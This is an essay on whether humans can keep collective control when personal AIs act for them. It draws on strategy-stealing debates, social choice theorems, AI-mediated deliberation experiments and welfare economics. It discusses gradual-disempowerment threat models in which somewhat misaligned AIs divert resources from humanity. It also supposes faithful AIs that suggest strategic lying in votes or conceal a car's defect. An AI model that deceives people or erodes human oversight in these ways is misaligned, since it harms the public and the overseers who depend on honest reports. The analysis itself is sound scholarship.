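Christiano answered that he had in mind preferences such as wanting an AI to acquire flexible influence for its owner and make sure that she stays in control of it, not "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". If she sees others gathering more useful resources than she is, she will want her AI to do the same. He later explained that by short-term preferences he meant what she would want on reflection, which may differ from what she would say if asked.

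Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You can see that your opponent's position is improving, but you still don't know where to move. All you can do is let your own AI, playing to win, choose every move.

If that is right, owners may be able to keep their shares of influence only by delegating nearly every decision to their AIs. Christiano could accept this, since owners would still decide how to use the influence their AIs win. In chess, moves matter only for their effect on the game. But when the insurer's AI competes for influence, its decisions include whom to insure and what to charge, and the people of the city have to live with those decisions long before anyone uses the influence gained.

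Wei Dai also worried that a rival might follow a strategy too obscure for humans to notice or understand. Christiano replied that a faithful AI of equal ability can find good strategies the same way the rival did, so nobody needs to watch the rival and copy it. Similarly, the first player in Hex uses a strategy that her opponent never actually plays. This seems a good answer as long as the AIs are equally able. If a nurse can afford only a weaker model, it may not be able to find the strategy.

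Wei Dai also doubted that the big decisions can wait. Flexible influence is valuable only if its owners can safely decide later how to use it, and sometimes whoever commits first has the advantage. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that give way to any commitment they know about, so each has a reason to commit early, before thinking things through. Finnveden answered that most of what AIs would think about in the meantime, such as how to design better cooling for computers, has no bearing on such contests and does no harm.

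### Equal shares of a smaller total

Even if all these objections failed, the argument would be about shares. It doesn't tell us how much there will be to share. Suppose ten blocs of countries each hold 10 units of flexible influence, 100 in total. One bloc's AI finds that spending 6 units on weapons would let it take resources from unarmed neighbors. The other nine AIs copy the strategy, as the assumption says they can. The weapons cancel out, so nobody takes anything from anybody, and each bloc has 4 units left:

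| | Each bloc's share | Each bloc's influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arms race | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| After the arms race | 10% | 4 | 40 |

Every bloc has kept exactly the same share but lost 60 percent of what it had. Copying protected each bloc from the others, but it also caused the loss. If nine blocs had declined to copy, the tenth would have taken some of their share.

Christiano deliberately puts little weight on the total because he is thinking about the very long run, in which most resources lie around distant stars. Decisions made now might change when people reach those stars by some decades, which hardly matters beside astronomical events that take many millions of years. Unless humanity goes extinct, the open question is mostly how much weight each person's preferences get. The missing 60 units matter a good deal more to someone who has to live in one of the ten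 blocs.

He also expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, because otherwise there would be changes they all preferred. He says this isn't obvious, since bargaining can fail. Wei Dai objected that this expectation amounts to assuming coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could be hard.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful on this point. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", he separates two dangers that he thinks people often confuse. The first is collective action problems such as arms races, which he calls *negative-sum dynamics*. The second is that the strategy-stealing assumption fails, so that some values lose to others even when nothing is wasted. Carlsmith considers the first problem easier because nobody wants the waste. The parties can foresee it and credibly commit to avoiding it, perhaps with the help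 of better technology, although he grants that this is "easier said than done".

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives some reasons to think that the most powerful actors would succeed in coordinating. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, and truthful AIs could tell their leaders where a race was heading. These governments and companies also deal with each other repeatedly, and repetition can often sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. But the paper also describes a future in which people use somewhat misaligned AIs to gain an edge over others. Each user's share of human influence rises while humanity's share of all influence shrinks. Faithful AIs would not divert resources in this way, but this is another case in which people can track their position relative to each other and miss what is happening to humanity as a whole.

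Preserving each group's share of influence also doesn't settle what the groups will decide together. If ten siblings inherit a million dollars, each can take a tenth and spend it as they like. If they inherit a house, their equal shares don't determine whether they will sell it, rent it out or neglect it. Christiano's distant stars are like the money, since groups could divide them up and use them differently. The nurse's city is more like the house, because whether its hospitals keep employing people will affect everyone who lives there and can't be decided separately for each group.

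### Stopping a minority

A majority doesn't have to compete with a minority on equal terms. Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but a minority can't always copy a majority's. In a summary posted under Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah adds that humans with 99 percent of resources could do better than keep pace, for example by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI. In a world of faithful AIs, the majority could tax the trust fund that never spends, inspect the sect's laboratories or cap the blocs' arsenals.

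To do any of this, the majority needs collective control. It has to decide whom to stop, share the burden and act before the minority grows too strong. Taylor's 99 groups could keep their shares without cooperating, but they would have to cooperate to shut anyone down, because nobody will act if each group leaves the job to the other 98.

Carlsmith thinks that majorities may have to do this, because some values could have a lasting advantage. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. An ordinary competitor gathers resources to use them, even if only to make paperclips. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 percent faster, and nobody who wanted the galaxy for something else could keep up without giving up that use. Nobody could persuade the locust to stop, as they might persuade a paperclip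 maker, because burning the galaxy is what it wants.

Carlsmith also gives more familiar examples. A competitor may be willing to lie, cheat or exploit people when a decent agent is not. The most effective strategy may involve causing suffering, which only some agents mind, and people who stop to reflect may lose to people who don't. A faithful AI will reproduce these differences between users. If the director of the city's hospital refuses to deceive patients, her AI will refuse too, but a rival hospital's AI may be willing to. He believes the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* is fundamentally about such disadvantages, which would persist after engineers had solved alignment.

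In answer to a question, he conceded that the locust example was a little unfair, since he had picked the value system to suit the problem. People only have to beat the value systems that actually arise and gain power, not every conceivable one. A commenter on the talk also questions how much locusts could take. The commenter puts the chance that defense beats attack in space at perhaps 80 percent. If it does, people could hold whatever they reached first, so doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. The commenter adds two dangers they consider comparable. A race to launch space probes could favor whoever reflects least, and an agent with very few resources might be able to set off a physical process that destroys everything. A 99 percent majority could not protect against the second danger unless it could police the remaining 1 percent everywhere.

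Carlsmith finds the remedy frightening too. Preventing some values from competing could mean having an authority enforce limits on reproduction, technology or military power. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. The authority might be incompetent or tyrannical, or might block improvements along with the values it was meant to stop. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such constraint.

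An audience member pointed out that the first locusts would be only half-locusts, and Carlsmith agreed that there is a gradient. Agents that care a little more about growth than others do tend to win. A majority would therefore have to decide how much single-minded growth is too much, and some of its own members would be growing faster than the rest.

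## Whether humanity can have a will of its own

A majority that wanted to cap the growth of a ruthless minority would first have to agree on a cap. Boards and parliaments often make such decisions, but it isn't obvious that humanity could. If eight billion people want different things, "what humanity wants" may not refer to anything, in which case nobody could say whether humanity was getting it.

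### Groups as agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group forms beliefs and goals, keeps them consistent enough to act on, and acts on them. A hospital can do all of this. Its board adopts a budget, its managers hire people accordingly, and if the budget conflicts with an earlier promise to open a new ward, the board has to drop one of them.

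Staying consistent is hard for a group because each new decision has to fit with its earlier ones. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes no and the party also opposes borrowing, it is left with popular policies that no government could carry out together.

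Firms and states have boards, courts and finance ministries to resolve such conflicts, but the world's population has few comparable institutions. The philosopher Bill Wringe points out in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* that most accounts of group agency seem to imply that the world's population is not an agent. Margaret Gilbert's account requires members who are jointly ready to act, and Peter French's requires a "corporate decision structure". Humanity's nearest equivalent to such a structure is the United Nations, but most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and any of five countries can veto a binding Security Council decision.

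Humanity may not need to be an agent in general to control a particular outcome, though. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs, governments meet regularly to review the evidence. If they can't reach consensus on tightening the limits for a chemical the treaty already covers, two-thirds of them can tighten the limits by a vote that binds the rest. So humanity has something like a decision structure for the ozone layer, even though it has none for most other things.

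Some philosophers think that talk of a group's will is only shorthand. Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that when we say a union wants something, we are indirectly talking about its members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, about how individuals align their intentions. The second account can be used to explain how people cooperate without assuming that the group has intentions of its own.

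One of List and Pettit's examples makes the shorthand view harder to hold. Three employees own a company and have to decide whether to give up a raise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of them doubts a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the raise. But for each condition, two of the three think it is met. If the company's rule is to vote on each condition separately and follow the results, it will buy the guard. "The company thinks the guard is worth the money" then can't be shorthand for what its members think, because none of them thinks so.

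A defender of the shorthand view could reply that the employees' votes and their voting rule explain everything the company does. That may well be true, but then the company's view depends on the rule as well as the members. Likewise, when people disagree, there is no fact about what humanity wants until there is a rule for combining their views, whether or not we call the result a group's will.

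### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose the nurse's city council has three members, who must decide whether to limit the use of AI for drawing up hospital rosters. They agree that the city should impose the limit if, and only if, hospitals are losing skills they will need and a limit would save those skills.

| | Hospitals are losing skills | A limit would save them | Impose the limit |
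|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each reason for the limit and a majority rejects the limit. This is the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, where a panel of judges can find by majority vote that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant is not liable.

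List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge a set of statements including P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". No procedure for combining their judgments can satisfy three conditions and always produce a collective view that is complete, consistent and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). *Universal domain* requires the procedure to work for every combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and closed. *Anonymity* requires it to give no member special weight. *Systematicity* requires the group's view of each statement to depend only on what members think of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

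Real groups avoid this problem by giving something up. The council could let its chair break the deadlock, which violates anonymity. It could vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows, which violates systematicity and in this case leads to the limit. It could also require a larger majority. If a group votes on k statements, its views will be consistent if each statement needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. The council votes on three statements, so each would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three councillors. They aren't unanimous on any statement in the table, so the council would have no view on any of them.

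Voting on the reasons also encourages lying. The second councillor believes hospitals are losing skills but opposes the limit. If she says they aren't, the first reason loses its majority and the limit fails. Her faithful AI would probably suggest this, at least if she cares more about stopping the limit than about being honest.

### Three blocs and three policies

Preferences can go round in circles too. Suppose that three blocs of countries with 100 votes between them have to choose whether to pause AI development, regulate it or race ahead:

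| Bloc | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | Pause | Regulate | Race |
| Regulators | 30 | Regulate | Race | Pause |
| Builders | 40 | Race | Pause | Regulate |

The builders may rank a pause above regulation because they think a pause would at least hold everyone back equally, while regulation would favor whichever countries wrote the rules.

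Pausing beats regulating by 70 votes to 30, regulating beats racing by 60 to 40, and racing beats pausing by 70 to 30. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the blocs vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the policy. Whatever the blocs decide, a majority will want to replace it. Being able to reverse decisions is part of collective control, but the blocs might spend most of their time doing it.

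In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that a cleverer voting method can't remove every such difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, when two or more people rank three or more options, no method of turning their rankings into a collective one satisfies all five of these conditions:

1. *Universal domain*: the method accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
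2. *Ordering*: the collective ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
3. *Weak Pareto principle*: if everyone ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
5. *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever everyone else prefers.

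Voting on two options at a time satisfies all of the conditions except ordering. Most familiar voting methods break the fourth condition instead. With three options, for example, the *Borda count* gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. For the three blocs, racing gets 110 points, pausing 100 and regulating 90. If the builders then move pausing from second place to last, behind regulating, regulating rises to 130 points and wins, while racing stays at 110. The winner changes from racing to regulating even though no bloc has changed its mind about which of those two is better.

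The builders could take advantage of this. If they prefer racing to regulating and regulating to pausing, an honest vote leads to regulation, but they can make racing win by pretending that regulating is their last choice. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting method that picks a single winner, accepts all possible rankings and can select at least three different options will sometimes reward such lies, unless it makes one person a dictator.

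One reply is that people rarely know enough about other voters to lie effectively, and that working out which lie would help is very hard under some voting methods. Personal AIs would weaken this reply, because they could gather the information and do at least some of the calculations for every voter. People might then have to treat votes as bargaining positions rather than reports of what voters want.

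### Sen's liberal paradox

A theorem by the economist Amartya Sen implies that giving people control of their own AIs could lead to a result they all dislike, even if they make choices only about their private lives. Majority rule can seem illiberal, because a majority could decide what color you paint your own walls. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) asked whether a society could let people settle such matters themselves and also respect the preferences everyone shares.

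Suppose the nurse and her brother can each decide whether to have an AI companion, a chatbot that people confide in as they would in a friend. Her brother loves the idea and thinks that his sister needs one even more than he does. He would most like both of them to have one, then only her, then only him, then neither. She thinks that companions are bad for people and would most like neither of them to have one. If only one of them does, she would rather it was her, since she would hardly use it and he would never put it down. She likes it least if both have one. In the table, 4 is a person's best outcome and 1 the worst:

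| | She has a companion | She has none |
|---|---|---|
| He has a companion | Him 4, her 1 | Him 2, her 2 |
| He has none | Him 3, her 3 | Him 1, her 4 |

He is happier with a companion whatever she does, and she is happier without one whatever he does. So he gets one and she doesn't, although both would prefer that she had one and he didn't. This happens even though each has complete control over a private matter and neither makes a mistake.

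Sen's own example involved a character called Lewd, another called Prude and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. His theorem is that no rule for combining people's rankings can do all of these things:

- accept every possible combination of individual rankings;
- avoid cycles;
- rank x above y whenever everyone does;
- give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

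In the siblings' case, "only him" has to rank above "neither" because that choice is his, and "neither" has to rank above "only her" because that choice is hers. But "only her" has to rank above "only him" because they both prefer it, so the ranking is circular.

If everyone controls their own AI, billions of people have a final say of this kind. Sen's theorem implies that these individual powers can conflict with the unanimity test for humanity's control, under which whatever everyone wanted would happen. The conflict can arise even among a few well-informed people whose AIs obey them.

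A trade may solve the problem. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two characters agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Similarly, the siblings' AIs could draw up a contract in which he gives up his companion and she takes one. But she would be tempted to leave hers switched off, and he would be tempted to get another in secret. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to look into their private lives, which is what a right to decide private matters is supposed to prevent.

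Another answer is that the paradox goes away if people's preferences are tolerant and not "meddlesome", which several authors have shown, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The brother wants his sister to have a companion more than he wants one himself, and most people are probably less concerned about how others spend their evenings. But people often have good reason to care how others use AI. For example, a patient isn't meddling if she objects to a hospital that no longer has anyone who can check its AI's work.

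Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, propose giving a person the final say over a choice only when it doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This would probably let people use AI however they liked for writing letters or planning holidays, but would limit a hospital's freedom to delegate to it. Somebody would also have to decide which effects are strong enough to count. If his sister's distress is enough, the brother loses the final say over his own companion. People would therefore have to decide together at least how far each person's control extends.

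Other critics reject Sen's description of rights, saying that a right lets you choose what you do, not how society ranks the outcomes. That may be a better account of rights, but it doesn't help the siblings. In the table, each of them chooses only what to do, and they still get an outcome neither wants.

### Doubts about the popular will

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as mathematical proof that populist democracy, in which the government carries out the will of the people, is impossible. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he argued that results depend so much on the voting method and the agenda that we can't know whether they reflect what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* similarly calls the theorem's tenor "deeply antithetical to the political ideals of the Enlightenment".

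But Riker still thought voting was useful, because it lets people remove officials they dislike. By his standards, humanity couldn't pass the majority test in any meaningful way, but it might still pass the reversal test. People can vote to leave a bad course without agreeing on where to go next, though they may then end up on another bad one.

Riker's critics reply that cycles are rare in practice. If each voter were equally likely to hold any ranking of three options, about 9 percent of large electorates would have no option that beats each of the others in head-to-head majority votes, and the figure rises with more options. But real preferences aren't random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie argued that nearly all of Riker's historical examples were mistaken.

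Preferences often have a structure that rules out cycles. They are *single-peaked* if people can place the options, such as tax rates, along a line so that everyone has a favorite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the favorite option of the voter in the middle beats every other. If the three blocs' options are ordered from pausing to regulating to racing, only the builders' preferences aren't single-peaked, because they like both ends better than the middle. If the builders ranked regulating second, regulating would beat racing by 60 to 40 and pausing by 70 to 30.

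Discussion may help create this structure by getting people to see an issue in terms of the same basic choice. This is consistent with evidence from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue before answering questions about it, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more research is needed. AI policy could be a difficult case because it involves safety, wealth and military power at once. Two countries that agree completely about safety may still disagree about who should be stronger. When people disagree along several lines, Black's result no longer guarantees a winner.

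A more modest defense of the idea that humanity can be in control is that people don't need to rank every possible future to avoid a few terrible ones. The cautious bloc, the regulators and the builders would all rank a nuclear war over AI last, so any method that respects unanimous preferences would rank it last too. This ranking is only partial, but it might be enough to prevent extinction.

People vote on policies rather than outcomes, and they disagree about which policies are dangerous. Even a unanimous vote can rest on a mistake. The encyclopedia describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Two blocs could both want an AI race for the same reason. Faithful AIs could help here, since honest forecasts might show at least one bloc that it was likely to lose. Vetoes are less useful against gradual disempowerment, because every step can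 look acceptable and the status quo is itself changing.

### AI-mediated deliberation

If discussion can align people's preferences, AI might allow far more people to take part. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements for the whole group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it.

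The researchers tested the system on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56 percent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and that it took account of dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. Group members' views also moved closer together. However, the preference for the AI was modest, and the groups didn't have to act on what they agreed.

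*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't say that deliberation should aim at consensus. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the machine a looser aim of finding "common ground", which they define as what people accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. The machine could therefore report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and the group could discuss the second point next.

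People still have to read, write and come back for another round, which limits how many can join in. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried having AIs take part on people's behalf. On their public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins debates on its own when it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. The agents write opinions, propose statements for the group and rank one another's proposals. The site combines the rankings by the *Schulze method*, which always reaches a result, even when majority preferences form a cycle. For the three blocs, it would in effect ignore the narrowest majority, the 60 to 40 for regulating over racing, and choose racing.

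By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The agents tended to sound alike. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical texts, compared with 0.649 for opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes about their users. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to each other. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default views were replacing those of the users.

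Such uniformity would undermine one of the best arguments for majority voting. Condorcet also showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right about a factual question, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters, each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. But if all 1,001 repeat what the same AI told them, and the AI is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 55 percent of the time.

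Users could correct their agents at any time, and the site emailed them an action to check each week. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted opinions ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the site's debates. Statements that represented the agents' views well tended to be vague. The site's own method did best on representation, but two AI judges rated its statements at only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether these specific statements reflected the agents' views better than a plain summary did. One preferred the specific statement in only 26 percent of comparisons,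 and the other in 87 percent. It is therefore unclear how much representation a group has to give up to get a statement it can use.

### Voting rules inside AI training

AI companies already combine people's preferences when they train their models, often without thinking of it as voting. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters disagree for reasons the training data doesn't record, this method amounts to a Borda count. It therefore has the weakness seen in the case of the three blocs, that the order of two answers can depend on how raters judge a third. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should draw on social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

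Researchers are also looking for alternatives to choosing a single winner. According to Low and colleagues, *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish and colleagues, gives methods for choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. If 30 percent of people favored a pause, roughly three out of ten statements would represent their view. Such a set could work well in a report to the council, but the council can't adopt ten different limits on AI rosters.

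If everyone has a personal AI, much of the combining of preferences happens in dealings between many models rather than in the training of one. Low and colleagues cite a proposal by Jarrett and colleagues for judging such representatives: an AI should lead the group to the same outcome its owner would have in person. The test is sensible, but perfect representatives would also reproduce their owners' deadlocks. If the three blocs would never have settled on an option, AIs that passed the test wouldn't either.

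## What the theorems on efficient markets promise

People who can't agree on a policy can still trade. The three blocs that couldn't settle on a policy for pausing AI could buy each other's wheat and computer chips without a vote. If markets turned billions of such private choices into a result that suited everyone, humanity might not need a collective will. Economists have proved a theorem that comes close to this, and it is the best formal argument that agents who each serve one person can together serve everybody.

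### The first welfare theorem

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that an "invisible hand" leads people who pursue their own gain to promote the public interest. Economists generally credit Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu with the modern version of the idea, according to Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*. In a market equilibrium, each person has bought the best things they can afford, each firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply equals demand. The *first welfare theorem* states that such an equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if four conditions hold:

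1. Markets are *complete*, so everything people care about has a price. This includes goods for delivery in ten years' time, or only if it rains.
2. Everyone is a *price-taker*, too small to influence prices.
3. There are no externalities.
4. Whatever people have, some small change to it would please them more. Economists call this *local nonsatiation*.

To prove it, suppose another way of producing and sharing out goods made the nurse better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, her new goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their income. If someone's cost less, the fourth condition implies that they could have bought those goods and used the leftover money to get something they liked even better. The new goods therefore cost more in total than everyone's combined income, which is the value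 of what people started with plus the firms' profits. To produce them, the firms would have to make more profit at market prices, but they were already making as much as they could, so the better arrangement can't exist.

This proof doesn't require anyone to vote, show goodwill or know what anyone else wants. The paradoxes of voting don't arise because the theorem doesn't rank efficient outcomes against each other.

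### Conditions that faithful AI could help to meet

The theorem assumes that people know what is for sale and work out the best use of every dollar. Stiglitz remarks that management in this model is boring, since managers only have to look up the right page in a book of blueprints. Faithful AIs would make real people and firms more like those in the model. The AIs could compare ten thousand mortgages for a customer or recalculate a factory's orders every minute. By making contracts cheaper to write and price, they might also create some of the missing markets. For example, an insurer might sell the nurse a policy that pays out if her specialty becomes obsolete.

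But faithful AI doesn't make firms small. A firm pays for research once, however much it then sells, so Stiglitz expects industries that depend on research to have imperfect competition. AI development is one of them. Externalities also remain, although the Coase theorem suggests that AIs might bargain over some of them. People will also still have different information. If a used car has a bad gearbox, the seller's AI will know, and it will keep quiet if the seller wants it to.

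### When price changes stop canceling out

The problems caused by unequal information extend beyond used cars. If a new bakery pushes up the price of flour, other bakers lose what the millers gain, so economists had long thought that such price effects cancel out. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that they don't cancel out when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete. They add that, for practical purposes, all economies meet this description.

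One of their examples is insurance. An insurer can't see how careful each customer is, so premiums depend on how careful customers are on average. Someone who stops checking her stove raises everyone's premiums very slightly, but she has no reason to take that into account. If the government subsidizes fire extinguishers a little, or taxes alcohol, fires become rarer, premiums fall, and the savings can be large enough to leave everyone better off. The government doesn't need to know who is careless, because it can apply the tax or subsidy to total sales. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that some such improvement almost always exists.

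Defenders of the invisible hand replied that the loss might be tiny if information is nearly perfect. Stiglitz granted that nobody can be sure, but pointed to models in which even a tiny cost of searching for a better price lets sellers charge the monopoly price. Others argued that private firms can do anything a government can. For insurance, this is true only if insurers can see everything their customers buy and set premiums accordingly, in which case taxes on goods would bring no further improvement. In reality, an insurer can't stop a customer from buying cigarettes elsewhere.

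Personal AIs might bring this special case closer. An AI that does all its owner's shopping has a complete record of it and could send that record to her insurer in return for a lower premium. She would give up privacy for efficiency, and the insurer would still need a way to check that the record was complete.

Greenwald and Stiglitz deliberately left out the politics of introducing their taxes, and they acknowledge that critics may therefore say they haven't shown that an improvement is possible. They proved that a better outcome exists, but reaching it requires a government that can choose the right tax and collect it. Even this correction to the market therefore depends on some collective control.

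### No market for steering civilization

Nobody owns or sells influence over where civilization as a whole is going. Shares carry votes on one company's affairs, and lobbyists charge for access to legislators, but a nurse who can insure her home against fire can't buy humans more say over how hospitals will work in 2060. Anyone who paid to preserve human influence would also be preserving it for people who hadn't paid, as with other public goods. Many of the people who will care most about 2060 haven't been born yet, so they can't bid.

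When a hospital compares the cost of human schedulers with the cost of AI, the price of the AI covers electricity, chips and engineers, but not any loss of society's ability to steer its future. The theorem's first condition therefore fails for that ability. A market in influence would not obviously be an improvement, because it would give the most influence to whoever could pay the most, which is why democracies forbid people to sell their votes.

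### An efficient way to lose influence

Even if all four conditions held, most people could lose nearly all their influence over what an economy produces. Imagine a town with 100 workers, who own nothing but their labor, and 10 owners, who have 100 machines between them. Output Y depends on the number of machines, M, and the amount of work, S:

Y = M^0.4 × S^0.6

In a competitive market with this formula, 60 percent of output always goes to pay for work, whoever does it. The owners then acquire AIs that do the same work as people and cost nothing to run. Firms pay the same for a unit of work from a person or an AI, so the workers' share of output is 60 percent times the fraction of the work that people do.

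| Machines | Human work | AI work | Output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 900 | 398 | 24 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 1,585 | 9.5 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |

By the third row the town produces almost 16 times as much as before, but wages have fallen by 84 percent. Every row is Pareto-efficient, because the workers could gain only if the owners gave something up. The theorem only rules out further gains from trade, given who owns what, and doesn't imply that a new technology will benefit everyone. In this example every worker finds a job at the going wage, so real workers might do worse. Stiglitz considered recurring mass unemployment the most telling evidence against the theorem's picture of markets.

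In the last row the owners have also built more machines, so wages are back at 60 and workers can buy as much as before, but their share of output is still 0.6 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live comfortably while less and less of the economy serves them. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even basic needs. The third row is a step toward that, and the fourth could be too if the owners outbid everyone else for land and energy.

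The share matters because firms make what buyers will pay for. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) put US consumer spending at around 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and labor's share at around 60 percent, and describe the second figure as remarkably stable for over a century. They infer that today's economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. But neither figure shows how many people do the spending. If the ten owners spent all their income on yachts, consumer spending would be 100 percent of output in every row of the table. Ordinary people could therefore lose most of their influence even if consumer spending didn't fall as a share of GDP.

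### How far labor's share might fall

Economists disagree about whether anything like the last two rows will happen. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) that it depends on whether AI can do every essential task. If some tasks still require a person, they become the bottleneck and labor keeps a substantial share of income in the long run. If none do, labor's share tends to zero. They expect the income to go to the owners of computers and robots rather than the owners of AI software, because software can be copied onto whatever hardware exists, while hardware stays scarce.

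Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, also expect almost all income to go to owners of capital under full automation. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has it all. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Full automation would also deprive poor countries of their main way of catching up, which has been to attract equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive.

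In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) calls a labor share of zero a "knife-edge". It requires either that people have no advantage over machines in any task, or that capital accumulates forever without its returns falling too low to attract savings. He finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, perhaps to 60 or 70 percent, and then stop. One reason is that fast progress makes last year's AI hardware obsolete, so investors must earn more just to replace what they have. If he is right, workers would lose a lot of influence but keep far more than the workers in the town.

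Wages can also rise while labor's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik's *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the fall in labor's share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation should raise wages in all twelve countries studied. In the baseline model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10 percent more AI lowers labor's share by about 1 percent while real wages rise. These results are good news for workers' living standards but less reassuring about their influence, since workers would direct a smaller part of a larger economy.

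### The second welfare theorem

The town could remedy this by having the ten owners in the third row give the workers 10 percent of their income. Each worker would then have 1.67 units, compared with 0.6 before AI, and each owner would still have 35 times as much as before AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes the same point with a model in which AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others'. Total output grows, so taxes on the winners can leave everyone better off, but the winners have to pay a growing share of their wages as AI spreads.

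According to the *second welfare theorem*, under some further technical conditions, a market can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if the government first makes suitable transfers between people. So a society that dislikes the result of its markets can redistribute what people own and then let them trade, instead of abolishing the markets.

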